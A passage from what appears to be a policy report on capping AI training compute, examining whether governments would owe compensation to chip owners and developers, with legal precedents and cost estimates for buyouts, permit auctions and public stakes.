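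The government can often restrict how property is used without compensating the owner. Courts usually weigh how much the owner loses, what the owner could reasonably have expected when investing, and what kind of rule it is. During the Second World War, the US government closed gold mines it considered inessential so that miners would do more useful work. The Supreme Court ruled in 1958 that the government owed the mine owners nothing. In a 1992 case about land, the Court added that owners of commercial goods should expect that new rules might make their property worthless.

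A training cap looks like an ordinary restriction on use, since owners could still rent out their chips for inference. It is less clear how courts would treat an order to switch chips off, because none has ruled on one. In 2002 the US Supreme Court decided that a 32-month halt to building near Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking requiring compensation, partly because the land would recover its value afterwards. Chips left idle for 32 months would lose much of their useful life. A treaty would not by itself remove an owner's constitutional rights.

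Germany's nuclear phase-out law of 2002 gave each reactor an allowance of electricity it could generate, which its owner could transfer to another reactor. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the government set closing dates that left some allowances unusable. The constitutional court ruled partly in the owners' favour, and in 2021 the government agreed to pay four companies about €2.4 billion. The case suggests that allowances can strengthen a company's claim to compensation if the government later tightens the limit.

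The United States had a similar experience with tobacco. Farmers had held production quotas since the 1930s, and when Congress abolished them in 2004 it arranged about $10 billion in payments to quota owners and growers. Congress had been more careful with sulphur dioxide permits. The 1990 law that created them states that they are not property rights, which lets the government reduce or cancel them without buying them back. A chip agreement would need similar wording in each country's law.

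### Buying out developers or chip owners

Governments might pay more than the law requires to reduce opposition. A few developers seem easier to buy out than thousands of chip owners, but the cost depends on what the government buys.

| What the government pays for | Approximate cost |
| --- | --- |
| All AI chips operating at the end of 2025, at $31,000 per H100-equivalent | $500 billion |
| The same chips at half that price | $250 billion |
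| All of OpenAI, at its March 2026 valuation | $852 billion |
| A quarter of OpenAI's value | $213 billion |
| Chip time for eight runs of 10^27 FLOP | $10–27 billion |

The OpenAI valuation comes from Morin (2026), who writes a newsletter, and it may have changed a lot since. The chip figures leave out buildings and power equipment, and they are out of date because the world's AI computing power grew about 2.6-fold in the following year. At half price, the late-2026 stock would cost roughly $650 billion.

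Buying one leading developer could therefore cost more than buying every AI chip that was running a year earlier. It would also achieve less, since the staff could leave and start another company. Paying developers for the runs that a cap interrupts is by far the cheapest option. The earlier forecast was for eight new models above 10^27 FLOP in 2027, and compensation for them would be at most about $80 billion, even if the cost of experiments tripled the total. That wouldn't satisfy shareholders who had expected the larger models to earn much more.

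Some politicians might prefer taking over AI companies to bargaining with them, as one reader argued in a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A. An American president would probably need Congress to authorise a takeover. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled against President Truman's seizure of steel mills because no law authorised it.

Under a freeze, many chip owners would need no compensation, because free permits would give them the scarcity rent. The largest losers, chipmakers and companies with unfinished data centres, have weaker legal claims. Nvidia, for example, would lose future customers rather than property. Compensating these companies would be a political choice, and auction revenue is the obvious source of funds. At a permit price of $1 an hour, auctioning all the permits would raise enough in just over two years to cover the $321 billion of supply commitments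 that Nvidia would have outstanding in January 2027.

Governments may also become part-owners of the companies they want to limit. Morin describes a proposal by OpenAI's chief executive to give the US government about 5 per cent of the company, worth around $43 billion at the March valuation. A public fund would hold the stake, modelled on Alaska's fund, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil money. The fund would give the public some of the gains from AI, but every voter who received a dividend would have a small financial reason to oppose a cap on OpenAI's training runs.

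A promise of compensation might also lead a developer to start a run it would otherwise have postponed, or an investor to buy chips in the hope of selling them to the government. Governments could discourage this by paying only for chips and runs that existed before they first announced the plan.
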